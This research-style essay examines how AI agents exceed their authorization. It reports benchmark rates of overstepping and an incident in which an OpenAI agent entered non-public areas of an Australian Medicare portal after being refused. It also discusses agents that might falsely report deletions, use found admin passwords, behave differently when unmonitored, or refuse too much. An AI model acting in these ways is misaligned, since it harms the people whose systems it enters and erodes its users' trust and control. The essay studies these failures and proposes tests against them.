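In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count an unauthorized action only if it changes something or reads from a listed sensitive place, such as a file that holds passwords, so looking through an ordinary file without permission doesn't count as overeager. They use fixed rules to flag overeager runs. In a check of 50 runs, the rules flagged every run that a human reviewer flagged, but the reviewer found about a quarter of the runs flagged by the rules acceptable.

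Qu and colleagues ran 500 harmless coding tasks with four products and found rates of overstepping from 0.2% to 27.7%. The product mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask. AuthorizationBench also used OpenHands but found almost no advantage for it. The two studies used different tasks and settings, and Qu and colleagues left out OpenHands runs that timed out, so it is unclear how far the gap would carry over to other work.

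In their most informative experiment, the researchers ran 76 tasks with and without a "Scope of consent" section in the prompt, changing nothing else. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the tasks with the section and in 17.1% without it. For two other models, removing the section raised the rate by 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points. However, the researchers had selected these tasks by hand. In the larger set, where the wording, the files and other features also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points.

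*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated security assessments, in which a client hires someone to look for weaknesses and specifies what they must leave alone. The limits were explicit, and the agent could reach its goal only by breaking them. Any attempt to cross a limit counted as a violation, even if it failed.

Eight models crossed a limit in 39% of runs overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 13% to 66%. A model judged most of these runs, and when a human expert reviewed 50 of the runs it had flagged, the expert confirmed only 36. Correcting for the judge model's errors lowers the range to roughly 4% to 62%. A model's skill didn't determine how often it crossed limits. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the goal more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits (81.1% of runs against 71.1%), but it crossed limits less often when there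 were (30% against about 66%).

| Measurement | What counts as overstepping | Can the agent finish without it? | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A listed act, based on a real case | Yes | 10.5% to 26.6% |
| Qu and colleagues | An unauthorized change, or an unauthorized look at something sensitive | Yes | 0.2% to 27.7% |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Any act across a stated limit, including failed attempts | No | 13% to 66% |

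Caldwell and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on what the same agents would do if a permitted route existed. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of that more common situation, in which an unauthorized shortcut is useful but not necessary.

### An OpenAI agent on an Australian government portal

Agents have also exceeded their authorization on real systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation, and the agent was at first denied some of the information it requested, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

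OpenAI said its models were looking up answers and available statistics for questions about Australia and "took actions we did not intend," as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agent viewed unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

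The agent's task was to look up available statistics. That did not authorize it to enter the non-public part of the portal, and OpenAI could not have given that permission because it had no authority over the Australian government's files. OpenAI said it didn't intend the agent's actions, which leaves open whether it had told the agent to stay out of restricted systems. But the denial of access was a sign that the owner had not agreed.

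OpenAI discovered the access on August 11, nearly eight weeks after it happened, while looking for misaligned activity by its models. It notified the Australian government on September 10. An agent's principal can therefore be slow to learn of an unauthorized action, even if it built the agent. According to ITPro, OpenAI also admitted in July that its agents had breached a production system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September it disclosed six other instances of misaligned behavior. These incidents show that the problem occurs outside simulated services. Estimating how often it occurs would also require a count of comparable runs in which the agents stayed within their limits.

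OpenAI reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The benchmarks above tested other models, so they neither support nor contradict this.

### Three explanations

Suppose the mailbox assistant deletes promotions under instruction A. It may have misread the request for suggestions as permission to delete. It may have understood the request and deleted the promotions anyway. Or it may have chosen deletion as a useful next step without ever representing whether the user had allowed it.

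The rate of overstepping can't separate these explanations. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent represents the limit when it chooses an action, $c$ the probability that it then has the limit right, and $g$ the probability that the limit then governs what it does. If staying within authorization requires all three,

$$P(\text{stays within authorization}) = r \times c \times g.$$

A failure rate of 19.2% would result if any one of $r$, $c$ and $g$ were 0.808 and the other two were 1, or if all three were about 0.93. The formula leaves out agents that stay within their limits by luck, but it shows that other evidence is necessary to tell which factors are low.

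Misreading is an unlikely explanation for the deletions under instruction A, because models that are shown an action can usually tell whether the user asked for it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios with a proposed action and asked whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed only in the instruction. In one pair, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting or to review her calendar and report any conflicts, and the proposed action is the same calendar edit. When the instruction didn't request the edit, every model was 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act.

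The three students who labeled the scenarios were less strict than the models. In 8 of the 12 pairs, at least two of them would have let the agent act even when the user hadn't requested the action. Many users might accept some of what benchmarks count as overstepping, although three computer science students are a small and unusual sample.

Misreading is more plausible when the instruction is unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found consistent violations when harmless instructions for managing software systems left details out. In such cases, agents can act on the wrong target or go beyond what the user meant. The "Scope of consent" experiment fits this explanation and the third equally well, because a written limit both clarifies the scope and brings up a subject that the model might otherwise not have represented at all.

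**Overriding.** ScopeBench is the best evidence for this explanation because its agents crossed limits that the prompt stated outright. Unclear wording is probably not the main cause, since agents crossed limits at similar rates overall whether the prompt was a casual message or a formal list of rules. In 46 runs, the agent obtained the forbidden answer but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which an agent recognizes that it has gone out of scope and looks for a permitted alternative until it runs out of turns. These agents recognized the limit by the end of the run, but they may not have recognized it when they crossed it.

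*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) examined the internal workings of three open-weight models. The models still had information about whether an action was unsafe when they were choosing what to do. But when the researchers altered a model's internal state to push its stated judgment toward "block", its preference for acting changed much less than when they targeted the action directly. The study concerns safety, so its results may not carry over to authorization, but they suggest how $g$ could be low without anything like a decision to disobey.

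Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that models had to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposed actions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, although asking was always an option. A model that would ask for permission when shown an action may never consider whether it needs permission when it builds the action itself. The late questions in AuthorizationBench fit this pattern.

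The drop in questions is real, but its cause is uncertain because the comparison changed several things at once. The models with tools didn't see a proposed action, their answers had a different format, and nothing in the task mentioned permission. Format alone can have a large effect. When Pochampally put the same judgment questions in five equivalent forms, one model's willingness to act varied by 52.5 points.

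Another of Pochampally's results seems to conflict with ScopeBench. Three models given an explicit rule about when to act and when to ask followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. The results probably differ because asking the user was a correct answer in Pochampally's tests, while an agent in ScopeBench that respected its limits had to fail its task. This explanation remains a conjecture because the studies also used different models.

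The Medicare incident looks most like overriding, because the agent continued after a refusal. But without its instructions or a record of its reasoning, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it treated the refusal as a limit on its authorization or as a technical fault.

The evidence suggests that agents exceed their authorization for different reasons in different situations. When an everyday request has an unstated limit, the agent probably often fails to represent the limit until something brings it up. When an explicit limit blocks the agent's goal, the agent more likely represents the limit but doesn't follow it. Misreading is the best explanation only for instructions that a careful person could also misread. None of these studies measured all three factors in the same runs, so confirming this would take an experiment that varies them separately.

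## What it would take for an agent to track authorization itself

An agent that tracked authorization would represent the limits of its authorization, including unstated ones, whenever it acted, and would change its behavior when the authorization changed. What it must represent depends on what kind of fact an authorization is.

### How saying "you may" changes what is allowed

Philosophers call the ability to change what someone may or must do a normative power. Examples include Hohfeld's legal powers and everyday abilities such as making a promise or letting a friend borrow a bicycle. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that using such a power produces its change "normatively" and not "causally". *Normative powers* (Pruss, 2022) gives one account of how this could be true. On this account, a person promises by using an ordinary ability, speech, and in the right context her speaking is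 part of what her obligation consists in, not a cause of it.

Ordinary events can also give people reasons. In an example from *Do We Have Normative Powers*, a boulder that falls onto a path gives a traveler a reason to swerve, but nobody has used a normative power. A change to the mailbox token is like the boulder because it affects what the assistant can usefully try. When the user answers "yes, remove those", she changes what the assistant may do without changing anything in the mail service.

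*Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* quotes Raz's 1986 definition, by which a person consents when she does something in the belief that it will change another's normative situation, that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. By this definition, Matt Robb did not consent to the sale of his keyboard when he chose "Always", because he thought Muse would still ask him before accepting an offer. Similarly, most users connect a mailbox to get the assistant working, without thinking of it as permission for every deletion the token covers.

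Philosophers disagree about whether giving permission requires communication. *Normative powers without conventions* defends the view that a person uses a normative power by communicating a suitable intention. On a rival view, which *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) describes, consent is a state of mind, and telling the other person merely informs him that he already has permission. If the mailbox user has silently decided that the assistant may delete her promotions, then on the rival view it may delete them before she says so. But the assistant can't know what she has decided, so on both views it should wait for some sign from her. The views differ only about whether an assistant that didn't wait would have acted without permission or happened to have permission without knowing it.

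### Why a missing permission is not a cost

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz introduced exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one example, a soldier's commander orders him to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives him good arguments against doing so. The soldier accepts that the friend may be right, but thinks the order means it isn't for him to act on those arguments.

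The user's control over her mailbox works in a similar way. The assistant should treat a tidier mailbox as a reason to delete something only if she has allowed the deletion.

An agent could instead treat a missing permission as one more cost. Let $F$ be the set of actions it can carry out, $A$ the set it is authorized to take, and $V(a)$ how much action $a$ helps with the task. An agent that weighs permission chooses the action in $F$ with the highest value of

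$$V(a) - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \notin A],$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty for acting without authorization. An agent that treats permission as exclusionary chooses the action with the highest $V(a)$ from $F \cap A$.

Suppose deleting promotions is worth 60 and listing them 20. With a penalty of 30, the first agent deletes them, because $60 - 30 = 30$ is more than 20. The second agent lists them. Raising the penalty to 50 corrects this case, but the first agent will overstep again when it finds a shortcut worth more than 70.

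Exclusionary reasons needn't exclude every other consideration. A house-sitter who has been told to stay out of the study may still enter it to put out a fire. Developers might still reasonably forbid an AI agent from making such exceptions, because it could too readily judge that a situation is an emergency.

### Following a rule and predicting a penalty

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart distinguished two ways of relating to a rule. Someone who watches traffic from outside may treat a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers who accept the rule treat the light as a reason to stop, and they criticize drivers who don't. Hart thought theories that reduce legal obligation to the likelihood of punishment leave out this second standpoint.

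If developers penalize an agent whenever they catch it overstepping, it could learn either to respect limits or to predict when someone will notice. Both lead to the same behavior when monitoring is complete, but they can lead to different behavior where it isn't, such as in a folder that nobody logs. Researchers could test for the difference by varying how likely detection appears while keeping the user's permission the same. An agent that respects the limit should behave the same way however likely detection seems. It should also tell the user if it discovers that it deleted something by mistake.

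### What the agent must represent

If an authorization exists because someone used a normative power, the agent has to know who used it and whether that person had it. It also has to know what she allowed and for what purpose. She can set an end date or change her mind, so it needs to know whether the permission still holds. In simplified form,

$$\text{may}(a,t) \iff \exists\,(g, S, p, T):\; g \text{ could grant it},\; a \in S,\; a \text{ serves } p,\; t \in T,\; \text{not revoked by } t.$$

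Here $g$ is the person who gave the permission, $S$ the set of actions she allowed, $p$ the purpose and $T$ the period. Any of these can change while the token stays the same.

| What the agent must know | What changes | What the agent may no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Who granted it | The user hands her team's shared mailbox over to a colleague. | Delete messages there on her instructions alone |
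| What it covers | She adds, "Leave the newsletters alone." | Delete newsletters |
| For which purpose | She let it read her doctor's messages to book an appointment, and it has booked one. | Use those messages to draft her request for sick leave |
| Until when | She told it to tidy up until Friday, and it is now Saturday. | Continue tidying |
| Whether she revoked it | She writes, "Stop deleting things." | Delete anything |

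The first item can involve more than one person. *Normative Powers (revised)* (Raz, 2019) distinguishes basic powers from chained ones, which one person confers on another by using a power of their own. A user's power over her work mailbox is chained because it comes from her employer. The agent doesn't need a complete history of the chain, but it should notice evidence that a link has failed, such as a message announcing that someone else now runs the mailbox.

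### Crossing access with authorization

A low rate of overstepping doesn't show that an agent tracks authorization, because an agent that never does anything also has a low rate. A better test would vary access and authorization independently. Researchers could run each of 200 mailbox tasks with a token that allows deletion and with one that allows only reading, both with and without the user's authorization to delete. The agent can see which rights its token carries.

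The table gives invented results for three imaginary agents. Each number is the percentage of runs in which the agent tries to delete the messages.

| | Agent P | Agent Q | Agent R |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can and may delete | 96 | 94 | 12 |
| It can but may not | 90 | 4 | 2 |
| It may but cannot | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| It neither can nor may | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The main measure compares the first two rows, where the agent has the same access:

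$$\Delta = P(\text{act} \mid \text{access, authorized}) - P(\text{act} \mid \text{access, not authorized}).$$

This is 6 percentage points for P, 90 for Q and 10 for R. Agent Q tracks authorization well. P's behavior depends mostly on its token. The second and fourth rows show that when P has no authorization, having the right token raises its rate of attempted deletions by 87 points. R has the lowest rate of overstepping, so a benchmark that counted only overstepping would rank it first, but it also fails to do most of what its users ask.

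An agent could still pass by matching words, for example by deleting when a request contains "delete" but not when it contains "suggest". The researchers should therefore change the five items in the earlier table one at a time, keeping the request the same where they can. Both versions might include the sentence "delete the old promotions until Friday" and differ only in the date on the agent's clock. Or the sentence might come from the mailbox's owner in one version and from a colleague with no authority over the mailbox in the other.

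AuthorizationBench provides part of this design, because it leaves the unauthorized action technically possible. But Zhang and colleagues don't vary whether the user has allowed the action, so distinguishing agents like Q from agents like R also requires looking at how many tasks each completes.

**Revocation during a task.** Suppose the user has authorized the agent to delete 300 messages, and after 120 deletions she writes, "Stop, keep the rest." Her token still works. The researchers count how many more deletions the agent makes after it receives this instruction. In a control run, she writes "I'm going to lunch" at the same point. If Agent Q makes 4 more deletions on average after the instruction to stop and all 180 after the remark about lunch (again, invented numbers), it is responding to the revocation. An agent that stops in both runs is probably just reacting to the interruption.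 The test should also include a run in which the agent has given some of the deletions to a subagent, because her request to stop covers those too.

**Authorized but blocked.** In the third row of the table, the user has asked for the deletions, but the agent's token only allows reading. The agent should tell her what it couldn't do and why. Suppose in 200 such runs it reports the block in 170, gives up without explanation in 18, claims to have deleted the messages in 9, and uses an administrator's password from an old email in 3. Only the last 3 runs exceed its authorization, but the other 27 failures also matter, because a user who doesn't know about the block can't decide whether to get the agent a token that allows deletion, and she may wrongly believe the messages are gone.

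### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) required much of what the crossed test measures. The assistant and the user had to share an understanding of which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. The assistant had to stay within that scope even when exceeding it seemed best for the user. In Raz's terms, this rule excludes the user's interest as a reason for exceeding the scope.

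OpenAI also suggested recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools, limits on those tools, a time limit, a maximum cost and additional details. The form had no separate fields for who granted the permission or for what purpose, although the free-text field for additional details could hold both. Every scope needed an expiry time, after which the assistant would stop until someone confirmed a new scope, and subagents had to obey requests to stop work.

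One example in the document mixes authorization with caution. A user asks the assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete old promotional emails. OpenAI's preferred reply offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The document says an assistant that starts deleting at once violates the guidance. But the user had asked for the deletions, so that assistant is careless about irreversible effects rather than acting without authorization. An agent that learned to ask after every such request would look more like Agent R.

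OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. The revision gives clearer guidance on authorization and moves control of side effects to the "user" level, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users can explicitly override instructions at that level, so a user who wants her promotions deleted without further discussion can presumably say so.

The limits on scope remain strict. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the examples:

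- A user asks the model to get a $150 flight-change fee canceled by any means. Customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.
- A user lets the model pay a supplier's recurring bills of less than $5,000 without asking. It must still stop if the supplier's bank details change.
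- An agent discovers during a task that some tests of models are running without supervision. It must stop work and alert people.

The first example is the blocked agent from the crossed test. In the second, the payment is still within the stated limit, but the user probably didn't mean to allow payments to a new account. The third requires the agent to report a gap in supervision. Hart's second standpoint would lead one to expect this, but an agent that only predicted penalties would have no reason to do it.

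According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revision also bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. He says many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He also disagrees with OpenAI about how easily a user should be able to revoke an instruction. Under OpenAI's approach, if a user tells the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model checks with her and orders it if she confirms. thezvi thinks she should be able to make the earlier instruction harder to undo. His proposal is attractive for bad habits, but it would be dangerous as a general rule because an agent might then refuse to accept a user's change of mind.

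Anthropic's equivalent document distinguishes the parties whose instructions its model Claude should weigh. The Decoder lists them as Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Each party can allow different things, so distinguishing them helps with the first item an agent must represent.

Neither company claims that its models fully behave as described. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* warns that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said that its models don't yet fully reflect the revised text and that it is exploring new training methods to help them internalize the principles. The documents are therefore evidence of the companies' aims, and the crossed test would be one way to measure how close the models come to them.

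### Training a model to check permissions first

One training method makes a model write out an authorization decision before it answers, uses a tool or refuses. *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches permission labels to the user, the available tools and any documents the model receives. The model then writes which permissions the request needs, which permissions the user has, and whether they match.

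If $C_{\text{req}}$ is the set of labels the request needs and $C_u$ the set the user holds, the model should go ahead only when

$$C_{\text{req}} \subseteq C_u.$$

The researchers created three kinds of training examples by changing the user's labels. In the first, the user holds all the necessary labels. In the second, she holds genuine labels but not the right ones. In the third, she holds only a "public" label. The second kind is the hardest because checking whether she has any credentials isn't enough.

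They trained three small open-weight models and tested them on five datasets. The models refused nearly all unauthorized requests. On a set of phone commands, they handled permitted requests about as well as models with ordinary training, with accuracies between 94.5% and 96.1%. But on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, their accuracy was 3 to 10 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

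Li and colleagues also tried to trick the models into answering hazardous questions. When the user held the wrong label, no attack succeeded more than 0.27% of the time. When the user held only the public label, one attack succeeded against the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, 9.12% of the time, and that model failed to refuse 6.54% of requests even without an attack. The other two models stayed at or below 0.27%. The researchers counted any reply without the word "Sorry" as a successful attack, so these rates measure failures to refuse, not how much hazardous information the models revealed.

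The method doesn't yet track authorization in the ordinary sense, because someone has to supply the labels. The mailbox user would hold the label for deleting messages under both instruction A and instruction B, so the model would approve the deletion either way. Li and colleagues trained something closer to access control inside the model. However, the same three steps could be useful with different contents. A model might write down what the user asked for, who she is, and whether anything has since changed her permission, and then decide. Training it to do this would require pairs of examples with the same labels but different authorization.

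### Would the agent only be imitating?

A model trained on such examples might write out an authorization check without using its result. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the text Qwen3-1.7B wrote before answering. When they inserted a false statement into its text for requests the user was allowed to make, such as that her permissions did not match, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. So the written check does influence what the model does, at least when the check favors refusal. Inserting a false approval would be a more important test for security.

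This experiment doesn't show that the model understands permission, but the aim doesn't require that. An agent does what its users need if it reliably changes its behavior with each of the five items in situations unlike its training. The objection would defeat the aim only if no such agent could exist. It does limit how far anyone should rely on a good test result, because an agent might recognize a test, or meet a kind of permission in real work that the test left out. OpenAI addresses the first problem by telling its models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like an evaluation, but researchers would still need to check whether the models follow that instruction.

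### Judgment, gates and questions

A technical gate is also more predictable than an agent's judgment. A read-only token prevents deletion every time, whereas the imaginary Agent Q tries to delete messages in 4% of the runs where it is able to but not authorized to. This is a good reason not to replace gates with judgment, especially for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. It is a weaker reason to rely on gates alone, since they can't enforce limits they can't detect.

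Narrow tokens and an agent that tracks authorization work better together. Suppose a broad token gives Agent Q 1,000 opportunities to delete something without authorization. If it acts on 4% of them, it makes 40 unauthorized deletions. If a narrower token removes 900 of those opportunities and the agent still acts on 4% of the rest, it makes 4.

Some critics worry that an agent that cared about authorization would ask about everything. OpenAI warned in the 2025 document that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve everything automatically. In AuthorizationBench, the agents that contacted the user overstepped less often, but that doesn't mean every agent should ask more.

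This objection is a reason to limit how much an agent asks, but it would defeat the aim only if agents couldn't tell which questions were worth asking. Agency law requires only a reasonable belief about what the principal wants, so an agent can go ahead when the instruction has one sensible reading. When it is unsure about several groups of messages, it can ask about them together. It may consider how much a question would inconvenience her when deciding whether to ask what she has allowed. This is compatible with treating permission as exclusionary, because the agent isn't weighing her convenience against a limit it already knows. To detect excessive caution, researchers running the crossed test should also record how often the agent asks when the user has already clearly authorized the action.

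### Can a tool track permissions without having duties?

DeMott's point that a program can't owe obligations might seem to rule out an agent that tracks authorization itself. Permission can't release the assistant from a duty it doesn't have, and under Raz's definition, consent changes *another's* normative situation.

The other party can be the company that provides or operates the assistant. That company may owe the user a duty not to interfere with her mailbox, and her instruction lets it act there through its software. The assistant only has to respond correctly to what she has allowed. Software already does this in simpler cases. A bank's payment system can track which checks customers have stopped, even if the system itself owes them nothing.

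The objection therefore doesn't defeat the aim, but it limits what people can conclude when an agent oversteps. They can say that the agent exceeded its authorization without blaming it or expecting it to pay for the loss. Blame and liability stay with the people and companies that built, supplied or used the agent, however well it tracks permissions.
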